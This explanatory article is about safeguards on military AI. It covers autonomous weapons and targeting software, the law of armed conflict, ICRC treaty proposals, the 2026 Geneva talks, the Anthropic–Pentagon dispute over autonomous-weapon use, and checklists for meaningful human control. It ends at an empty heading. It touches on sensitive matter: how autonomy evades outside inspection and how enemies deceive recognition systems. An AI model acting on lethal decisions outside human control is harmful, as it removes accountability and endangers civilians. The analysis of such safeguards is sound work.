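# Human control, staged inspection and rules of engagement as safeguards for military AI

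## The risks of military AI and the safeguards proposed against them

Armed forces use much of their artificial intelligence (AI) for work with no direct connection to killing, such as personnel records, maintenance, supply and cyber defence. The controversy is about software that proposes targets to the people who choose them, and weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Mistakes in either can kill civilians, hit the attacker's own troops or push a crisis into war. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have proposed four kinds of safeguard: moral limits on what weapons may do, inspection in several stages, rules of engagement, and human control.

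In a hypothetical case, a drone unit has orders to stop enemy military vehicles on a road behind the front line. Army trucks carry ammunition along the road, but farmers, buses and families fleeing the fighting also use it, and some civilians drive the same make of truck as the army.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. In a simple system, sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and software compares the readings with a stored description of a type of target and triggers a strike if they match. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, calls this description a "target profile" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Whoever launches the weapon does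 not choose, and probably will not know, which object it will strike or exactly when and where. For example, the drone unit might load an aircraft with the profile of an army truck and send it to circle over ten kilometres of road, where it would attack the next vehicle that matched.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for people to decide on. For example, a unit's drones could send video to software on the ground, which marks probable military trucks on an officer's screen. The unit attacks a truck only if the officer orders it. An autonomous weapon could use the same recognition program, with the same rate of error, but it would attack after a match without waiting for an officer's order.

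A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The human-factors researcher Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that Phalanx and Goalkeeper, two ship-defence guns from the 1970s, find and fire on incoming threats without it. The ICRC counts even a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, since the victim's weight or presence sets it off. A drone does not become an autonomous weapon just because it steers itself or stays locked on a truck that an operator has already picked.

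Writers describe the operator's role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon operates without this supervision once activated. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these phrases to the categories in US policy, where a weapon with a human in the loop is "semi-autonomous".

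Under the current US directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected a target. The weapon that then homes in on those tanks is semi-autonomous, and the operator is in the loop. If the operator specifies only a model of tank, the weapon selects the targets itself and counts as autonomous, even if the operator can override it. Other governments define these categories differently, and states have no agreed international definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers this gap critical now that the Pentagon is putting AI into weapons.

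Both kinds of system are in service in 2026. The ICRC reports that armed forces use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene. According to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), analysts have noted that Russia has used newer ones in Ukraine and the United States has used them in Iran, though they are not yet widespread. As of March, senior US defence officials had not publicly confirmed that the country had developed any such weapons. Software that generates targets is far more common. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told Gulf News that its growing role was visible in the war against Iran, where US forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day. Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports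 that President Trump directed the military and security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Two months later its planners had near-term deadlines to meet, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

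### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, although it does not mention them by name. Three of its duties apply to every attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets them out, and the International Committee of the Red Cross also treats them as customary law.

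Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets this test. A farmer's truck that the army has requisitioned to carry soldiers meets it only while the army uses it that way. Once the farmer has it back, the truck is a civilian object again, though its outline and engine heat are the same. The duty also protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds leave them defenceless.

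Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Some civilian deaths can therefore be lawful. An ammunition truck stopped beside a full bus is still a military objective, but the attacker must weigh the passengers' lives against the value of destroying the ammunition.

Precaution is the duty to do everything feasible to spare civilians. The attacker must verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. If the ammunition truck will be alone on the road in ten minutes, the unit may have to wait. The ICRC holds that the duty may also require the unit to use a remotely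 piloted drone instead of an autonomous one, if the piloted drone could do the job and let a person call off the strike.

The ICRC's concern is that all of these judgements depend on a particular place and moment, yet a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to make them in advance, for every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. In an example close to that of the drone unit's road, the ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, and so unlawful. The US government is more hopeful. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. The two positions could both be right in different situations.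 A recognition system may well be better than a tired gunner at telling a tank from a bus, but still be unable to detect that the farmer has his truck back.

### Three harms

Public debate about military AI focuses mainly on unlawful or mistaken killing. A killing can be mistaken without being unlawful, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A unit that checked everything it could and still hit a family may have broken no rule, so a safeguard that secures only legal compliance would not prevent all such deaths. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2026 that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Any such system is also less reliable in war than in tests, because an enemy tries to deceive it with decoys, false signals and hacking.

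A weapon may also strike its own side. The US directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including civilians and friendly troops. Fire on friendly troops deserves separate attention because preventing it requires different information. An operator who knows everything about civilian traffic on a road may not know that an allied patrol drove onto it an hour ago in captured trucks. Schraagen notes that automatic ship-defence guns will also destroy a friendly object if it fits the speed and angle of approach that operators have set.

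Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including the step from crisis to war. Suppose the road runs along a border and the drone destroys a truck belonging to a neighbouring state's army. That government would see an attack without knowing that a software error caused it, and would have to decide quickly whether someone ordered it. A lawful and accurate strike can also cause escalation, for instance if the truck was carrying both ammunition and military advisers from a powerful ally of the enemy. That target would have passed checks for both legality and correct identification.

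### Where the safeguards act

Moral limits apply long before the unit receives its orders, when a government decides which weapons to build, buy or use. The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, in places where there are no civilians. The unit could not send a self-targeting drone over this road, however good its software, because civilians drive on it. The treaty's main purpose is to prevent unlawful killing, but there is also an objection of principle, which would hold even if the weapons made no errors. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric described the targeting of humans by machines as a moral red line.

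Staged inspection is a series of checks on the weapon and later on each proposed target. Before a state adopts the drone, its lawyers conduct a weapon review to determine whether forces can use it lawfully, and engineers test whether it can tell an army truck from a farm truck at dusk or in rain. During operations, target validation checks that a proposed target is a lawful military objective and still matches its description in the records. Staff might compare the marked truck with fresh video and the reported positions of friendly patrols. These checks help reduce mistaken killings and friendly fire. Adding stages improves safety only if they can fail independently. If the software, the analyst and the lawyer all rely on one map, and the map shows a depot where there is now a clinic, the same error defeats all three checks, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

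Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where, against whom and with what force troops or weapons may attack. The unit's rules might permit attacks on armoured vehicles only, keep all fire north of a river along which friendly troops are stationed, and forbid any strike within five kilometres of the border without approval from a higher headquarters. Such rules can reduce each of the three harms, but they matter most for escalation, because they let political leaders and senior commanders forbid attacks that the law would allow.

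Human control is the last safeguard to act. An officer who sees children in the back of the marked truck can refuse the strike. If the drone selects its own targets, a supervisor has to notice the children and stop it before it dives. In principle, control guards against all three harms, because a person can notice things that the designers, the inspectors and the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. But it can easily exist in name only. An officer whose system has been right two hundred times that day may become more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Control also involves many people besides this officer. Choosing targets for a campaign can occupy hundreds of people over months, as Schraagen notes, and the officer at the screen may have little chance of catching a poor decision made early on.

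### Origins of the debate

The vocabulary of human control dates largely from two documents that appeared within five months of each other. On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued the first version of its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Gubrud's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), this made the United States the first country with an official policy on autonomous weapons. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch had just published the report *Losing Humanity* and was calling for a broad ban. Gubrud, writing for another group that wanted a ban, read the directive as a rejection of one because it presumed that the United States would develop and use such weapons under guidelines.

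The British campaign group Article 36 was responding to the UK government. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step". The note said this would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group argued that the word "meaningful" was necessary because a person always sets the parameters of a mission, and that alone is not enough control. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), said control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. The group also disputed the ministry's view of the law. No formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes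 excessive, so the group held that proportionality requires a moral judgement by someone free to decide otherwise, which better software would not supply. What "meaningful" control requires in practice is still disputed.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* recorded that level of support halfway through the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The conference nevertheless ended without a mandate to negotiate such an instrument. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and members instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument of unsettled legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls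 short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both US and Russian opposition. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Before the talks opened, Rickli had complained that the agenda was too narrow because it left out much of what armies now do with AI, above all generating targets for people to approve.

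## Setting moral limits on weapons and getting them kept

The Geneva talks concern the earliest safeguard, which is for governments to give up some weapons and restrict others. If the drone unit's government never buys a self-targeting drone, nobody has to test it, write orders for it or supervise it. But the government also gives up every lawful use of the weapon, so supporters of a ban have to explain why careful use would not be enough. They argue that it is difficult to judge each strike in advance, and they also appeal to human dignity, public conscience and the need for someone to answer for each death.

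### Human dignity

When it first called for a treaty, the ICRC (2021) argued that a decision to kill is morally responsible only if a person has deliberated over it. A person can recognise the target as a human being and may choose not to fire even when the law allows it. Software, however sophisticated, has no moral agency. A weapon that fires when sensor readings match a profile therefore reduces its victim to data, which the ICRC calls "death by algorithm".

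One reply is that war has never given most of its victims this kind of consideration. A gunner shelling a trench from twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the soldiers in it, yet few people think artillery is an affront to dignity for that reason. Defenders of the argument can answer that someone still chose to shell that trench at that hour and could have chosen otherwise. It is harder for them to answer the objection that a machine might make fewer mistakes and so kill fewer civilians. Insisting on a human attacker would then mean more civilian deaths, and anyone who treats dignity as an absolute has to accept those deaths.

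The argument's scope is also unclear. The ICRC acknowledges that people who object to algorithms deciding who lives do not always specify whether they mean all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people. A drone that homes in on tanks kills the crews, who could object on the same grounds as an infantryman. The ICRC considers the ethical concern most acute when a weapon targets people directly, but its clearest reason for treating the tank differently is legal. A tank remains a military objective from one hour to the next, while a soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds by surrendering or collapsing wounded, in too many ways for a target profile to list.

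### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about blame in *Killer Robots* (2007). He began from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it. He then imagined a weapon that chooses targets for its own reasons and bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not foresee what the weapon would do after learning from experience, and may have warned the buyer of the risk. The commander sent it on the mission but did not choose the target and could not predict it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that none of them could fairly be blamed, so armies should not use such weapons. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who can escape adults' control without being responsible enough to take the blame themselves.

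The argument depends heavily on the weapon being unpredictable. As the ICRC reads the law, the people who plan, order and carry out an attack remain accountable for its lawfulness and cannot hand that duty to a machine. A commander who sends a drone set to attack trucks over a road full of farmers has taken a foreseeable risk, much like one who lays mines there, and can fairly be blamed. If a thoroughly tested weapon did something nobody could have foreseen, there might be no one to blame, but the same is true when a careful pilot bombs a building that turns out to shelter families.

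Sparrow's argument is therefore much stronger against opaque weapons than against simple ones. The ICRC's 2021 paper makes the related practical point that it becomes hard to hold anyone to account for a violation if nobody can explain why a weapon struck a particular person. The more people who share in building, testing and launching the weapon, the easier it is for each of them to blame another.

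### Could machines obey the rules better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a moral argument for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expected them to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, and Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property needlessly. A robot feels none of these emotions, and because it does not need to protect itself, it can risk destruction while it makes sure of a target. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended shot against coded rules and block any that broke them.

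The ICRC replied in 2021 that people use weapons in either case, so the relevant comparison is between people attacking targets they have chosen and people launching weapons at targets they have not specifically chosen. This comparison removes much of the advantage Arkin claims, because the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is also out of danger and can wait. Engineers could also fit the ethical governor to a weapon that a person fires, where it would add a check without removing one.

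Arkin's case is stronger where jamming has cut the link between drone and pilot. The alternative to an autonomous drone may then be an artillery barrage, which could kill more civilians. The ICRC maintains that autonomy reduces accuracy in any case, because the user knows less about what the weapon will strike. It argues this from how the weapons work and gives no figures from trials or combat. The effect on accuracy could well differ between a radar station in a desert and a truck on a busy road.

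### Public conscience

Under the Martens clause, which the Geneva Conventions repeat, "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" continue to protect people where no specific rule does. Campaigners infer that widespread revulsion at killing by machine should carry legal weight. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can outlaw a weapon. A survey can help to establish whether people feel this revulsion.

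*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. In the other three, AI identified possible targets for air strikes, suggested attack options during combat, or ran a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

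The autonomous defence system got the lowest average rating in every country, but only in the United Kingdom did that average (3.89) fall below 4, the midpoint of the scale. (The paper at one point gives the midpoint as 3.5, which does not fit a scale from 1 to 7.) Respondents also said whether they agreed with three moral objections, such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who agreed more strongly were less favourable to the autonomous system (standardised coefficient −0.17), but moral objection had almost no relation to support for the six uses taken together (−0.02). A belief that AI benefits society predicted support much better, even for the autonomous system (0.74).

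This is weak support for the claim that public conscience already forbids autonomous weapons. Many people apparently agree that machines should not decide who dies and still find such a system tolerable. But the question was mild. It described a defensive system attacking "enemy units" and did not mention civilians or mistakes, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that people would have objected more strongly to an offensive weapon. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct reasons to hold a view. Campaigners can more safely cite the consistency of the answers. In nine countries with very different governments and enemies, people were least comfortable with the one use that involved lethal force without a human decision.

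### Is existing law enough?

Some governments accept that autonomous weapons need limits but consider a new treaty unnecessary. At the November 2026 conference, Russia argued that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons, according to JURIST. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarizing Guardian reporting, notes that the United Kingdom has also argued from existing law. If the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, sending a self-targeting drone over a crowded road is already illegal, and a treaty that repeated this would add little.

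The ICRC partly agreed with this in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, saying that existing rules constrain all autonomous weapons and prohibit some outright. But it was concerned that states draw different conclusions from the same rules. One government's lawyers may decide that a commander can foresee a drone's strikes well enough for an hour over ten square kilometres, while another's accept a week over a province. Both would be applying the duty of distinction in good faith. A treaty could settle the matter in advance, and could also set limits that go beyond present law for ethical reasons.

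States have often added specific rules for weapons that the general rules of war already covered. The general rules applied to landmines throughout the twentieth century and were enough to condemn many individual uses, but they did not stop armies from laying mines. States found it necessary to restrict mines in 1980, to tighten the restrictions in 1996 with requirements such as fencing and monitoring, and to agree a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC's position paper credits that ban with a vast fall in the number of victims.

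### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC proposes two bans on autonomous weapons and a set of limits on all those that remain lawful. It made these recommendations in 2021, repeated them in its current position paper, and followed that in August 2026 with a working paper on the elements of a treaty (ICRC (2026)). The table lists the position paper's terms and their hypothetical effects on the drone unit.

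| Rule | What the ICRC proposes | Effect on the drone unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | No autonomous weapon whose design or use prevents the user from understanding, predicting and explaining how it functions and what effects it has | No drone that revises its own profile of an army truck during flight |
| Ban on anti-personnel weapons | No autonomous weapon designed or used to target people directly | No drone that searches for infantry |
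| Limit on targets | Only objects that are military objectives by nature | Tanks and radars, but no requisitioned farm trucks |
| Limit on duration and area | A restricted period and geographical scope of operation | A short flight over a defined stretch of ground |
| Limit on scale | Restrictions that include the number of attacks the weapon can carry out | A fixed number of strikes for each launch |
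| Limit on situations | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | No use over this road while civilians drive on it |
| Human supervision | As far as feasible, a user who can supervise effectively, intervene in time and switch the weapon off; otherwise a mechanism that destroys or disables it | A working video link and a stop command, or a drone that disables itself |

A weapon must meet all of the limits at once. A drone that attacks only tanks would still break the rules if it flew over a town, and so would one that stayed over empty desert but attacked any vehicle it found. The ICRC gives no maximum number of hours, kilometres or strikes. Negotiators would have to set these or leave them to commanders, and a limit without a figure is easy to interpret loosely. Treaties can include figures. For example, the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts a weapon from its ban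 only if, among other conditions, it holds fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each is designed to engage a single target object.

The ban on unpredictable weapons could be the hardest provision to agree on, because its scope depends heavily on how strictly states read it. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects. A machine learning program learns to recognise a truck from thousands of examples, and even its designers may be unable to explain why it classified a particular image the way it did. A strict reading would ban much of what armies are now developing. But the ICRC also writes that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". A government could argue that a recognition program meets this standard if engineers have tested it extensively and it does not change after installation.

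The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes the other limits it recommends as in line with current military practice. Armies already keep most autonomous weapons away from civilians. Many are fixed in place, and most run in autonomous mode only for short periods. In 2021 the ICRC knew of none in use against people, apart from landmines. A treaty on these lines would therefore take away few weapons that armies rely on today, but the military powers are reluctant because it would limit their future options.

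### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. In October an Ireland-led coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had proposed that an expert group negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and present a draft protocol, an additional treaty under the convention, that same year. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for bans similar to the ICRC's. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

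The opponents gave several reasons besides their view that existing law is sufficient. The United States largely wanted individual states to set their own controls. Russia insisted that humanitarian concerns be balanced against states' defence interests, and raised procedural objections. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes Russia's resistance to a wish, shared by the United States and other leading developers, for more freedom to develop such weapons.

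Opponents did not need many allies. Under the consensus rule, any one of the convention's 128 member states can prevent an agreement. Russia used this power on the opening Monday to block the agenda. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, followed the text through the rest of the week:

- By Thursday evening the main parts of a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 were in square brackets, the mark of disputed wording. Someone had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
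- On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night the treaty's supporters gave up the commitment to a protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two on Saturday morning the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
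- By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final mandate gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favourably. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. For supporters of a treaty, the main problem is that consensus applies again at every later stage. A state that dislikes the draft in 2028 can refuse to adopt it or accept it only as a voluntary text, so the majority has a strong incentive to weaken the draft in advance.

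Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A 2003 protocol covers clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.) No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions do not bind states. One of its committees approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Supporters could also avoid the veto by negotiating a treaty among themselves, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and would probably stay out of this one too.

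### Why outsiders cannot see who decides

If the powers did sign, each would want to know that the others were keeping their word, and autonomy is unusually difficult to inspect. Under nuclear arms treaties, inspectors could count missiles and satellites could photograph silos. But a drone that waits for an officer's approval may be the same aircraft, with the same camera and warhead, as one that attacks by itself. According to the ICRC's 2021 paper, many remotely controlled weapons can already identify, track or select targets, and making them apply force autonomously may take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine. The paper gives the example of sentry guns at some borders and bases, which select human targets automatically but still need an operator's permission to fire. Manufacturers have already offered versions that do not need permission.

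Letting inspectors read the software would only partly help. They would need proof that the program they read was the one running in every drone, and that the army would not install a second version when war began. Few governments would show a rival their code, because it might reveal how to deceive the sensors or jam the weapon. The code also would not show how people behave. A program might require an operator to press a button before each attack, while standing orders told the operator to press it every time.

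After a strike, the wreckage of a truck does not show whether a person or a machine selected it as a target. A government accused of using an autonomous drone can reply that an officer approved the attack, but if the truck was full of civilians, that defence amounts to admitting that somebody chose to hit them. Armies could make such claims easier to check by keeping a sealed electronic record of each approval and showing it to investigators after a disputed attack. However, each army would control its own records and would probably not agree to open them during a war.

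Outsiders can check compliance with some of the ICRC's other limits more directly. They may be able to establish how long a drone can fly, how many warheads it carries and whether it was over a town. These facts make a violation more or less plausible, but the limits apply only to autonomous weapons, so an accuser still has to show that the weapon chose its own target.

### Fear of a rival's advantage

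Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described the situation in 2026 as a "prisoner's dilemma". The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. For example, two rival states might both promise not to use autonomous weapons against people. Each scores 3 if both keep the promise and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gains an advantage and scores 4, while the other scores 1. Whatever its rival does, a state scores one point more by breaking the promise, so both break it and end up with 2, although both would have preferred 3.

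Repeated dealings can make the promise worth keeping, provided that each side can catch the other cheating. Suppose the game is played every year, and each state will abandon the promise for good once it discovers a violation. A cheat then gains one point a year until discovery and loses one point a year afterwards. If governments value each year's score at a fraction *d* of the year before, and discovery takes *n* years, keeping the promise is the better choice only when *d*ⁿ is at least one half. If *d* is 0.9, violations must be discovered within six years. If they are never discovered, cheating is always the better choice. The scores are invented, but they show why the difficulty of inspecting software matters so much, since a government may sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still refuse to rely on it.

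The dilemma disappears if the weapon brings no advantage. An army gains little from a drone that cannot tell its own trucks from the enemy's. The ICRC observes that today's limits on autonomous weapons partly reflect such military reasons, including the safety of friendly forces. These reasons will weaken as the technology improves, so armies' restraint today is poor evidence that they will be restrained later.

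Rivalry has already affected much milder commitments. Only 35 of the 85 states at a 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a non-binding statement of principles on military AI that called for human control, clear lines of command and thorough risk assessment, according to BTW Media. Neither the United States nor China signed. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts that the US National Security Strategy of 2025 promises dominance in autonomous weapons, and that a memo from Hegseth in January 2026 set out a plan to speed up military AI. In June the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 added to the pressure for speed. Binding treaties are vulnerable too. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the ban on anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.

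The same fear may affect public opinion. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw more danger in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but found them slightly more supportive. People who consider AI powerful and dangerous may not want their own country to be without it. The survey could not test this explanation against others, such as that some respondents tend to rate everything about AI as important.

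The ban on blinding laser weapons shows that such prohibitions can hold. States agreed to it in 1995, before any army had used the weapons in battle, so no government had to give up a weapon that it or its enemies already depended on. The ICRC considers such early bans the most successful. It is too late for an early ban on autonomous weapons that attack missiles and radars, but one may still be possible for those that target people.

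### Limits set by a supplier

A company that makes military software can also set limits by refusing to sell it for certain uses. The main test so far is the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic. In 2025 the department awarded contracts to several developers of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026), an opinion article critical of the department, describes how the department's ambitions then grew from administrative help to command decisions. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration pressed the company to remove the restriction, and Anthropic refused.

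The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordering Claude removed from all military systems. The label is meant for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage or spy on US forces, but the government applied it to an American company after a disagreement over terms of use.

Anthropic's case rested mainly on Amodei's judgement that even the best models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a developer knows unusually well how its model fails. A company is also normally free to decide what it sells and on what conditions. The restriction was narrow, since it does not stop an army from using the same model to recommend targets to an officer.

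The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. According to Getto, it regarded the requirement for a human in the loop as an "unacceptable" operational delay. It also has a constitutional argument, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. A commander who relies on a model in battle also needs to know that the supplier will not withdraw it over a disagreement about an operation. These are good reasons for a government to avoid contracts with restrictions it dislikes, but weaker reasons to treat the supplier as a security threat, because the Pentagon could have bought another company's model.

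Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March 2026. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. The dispute was still unresolved in late May.

Even a company that wins such a case can protect little more than its own product. The Pentagon had other suppliers from the start, and a developer that refuses a military use risks losing the business to one that accepts it. Companies therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as states. A supplier may also be unable to tell whether the armed forces are respecting its terms, particularly on classified networks. If an army uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer has no practical way to withdraw it.

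Getto calls on Congress to write the limits into law rather than let the Pentagon or Silicon Valley set them alone. His proposals include a human in the loop for every decision on lethal force, an explanation that a commander can read before acting on a recommendation, and records of each military use of AI that investigators can audit. Such a law would bind every American supplier equally and would not need Russia's agreement. But it would restrain the United States even if its rivals did not accept similar rules, and opponents of the law in Congress could raise the same objection that the military powers raised in Geneva.

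## Specifying what human control must consist of

A law requiring a human in the loop, as Getto proposes, would still leave open what that person must know, how long they must have to decide, and whether they may refuse. The phrase "meaningful human control" leaves the same questions open, and an inspector or a court can apply it only if someone breaks it down into testable conditions.

### Article 36's checklist

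In its first report, in 2013, the group Article 36 named three conditions for human control, which the legal scholar Lena Trabucco sets out in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In 2016 the group published a longer list, which mainly added that the technology must be predictable. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier reviews to identify much the same elements in other writers' definitions.

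The 2016 list has four elements. An inspector visiting the drone unit might turn them into tests like these:

- **Predictable technology.** Engineers have measured how often the software mistakes a farm truck for an army truck in this light, weather and traffic. Nobody may change the software without new trials.
- **Accurate information for the user.** The officer can explain why the software marked a particular truck, how old the picture is, and what the sensors cannot detect.
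- **Timely judgement, with the ability to intervene.** The officer has an agreed minimum time for each decision, and a stop command reaches the drone before it dives, even if the enemy is jamming the link.
- **Accountability.** A record names the person who approved the attack and the evidence they saw, and that person had the authority to refuse.

Article 36's list does not specify an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of seconds. Somebody has to choose these figures, and much of the disagreement between governments is about who should choose them and how strict they should be.

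The elements also depend on one another. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, starts with awareness. A commander who understands the weapon and the place where it will be used can choose a suitable weapon and restrict where it operates. Its effects are then more predictable, and a person who could predict them can fairly be held responsible for them. Awareness can fail because the user has poor training, trusts the machine too much or knows too little about the surroundings. The inspector should fail the drone unit if its officer cannot explain what the software measures, even if the unit's records are perfect.

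Trabucco doubts that the 2013 conditions amount to a distinct standard. She argues that the law already requires attackers to gather information, and that accountability cannot affect how the weapon behaves because it comes after the attack. But a checklist lets an inspector find a gap before anybody dies, and a commander who expects to answer for deaths has a reason to cancel a doubtful launch. It is harder to answer her objection to the positive action, which is that the army loses the speed it wanted from an autonomous weapon if a person must start every attack.

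### Theories of what control is for

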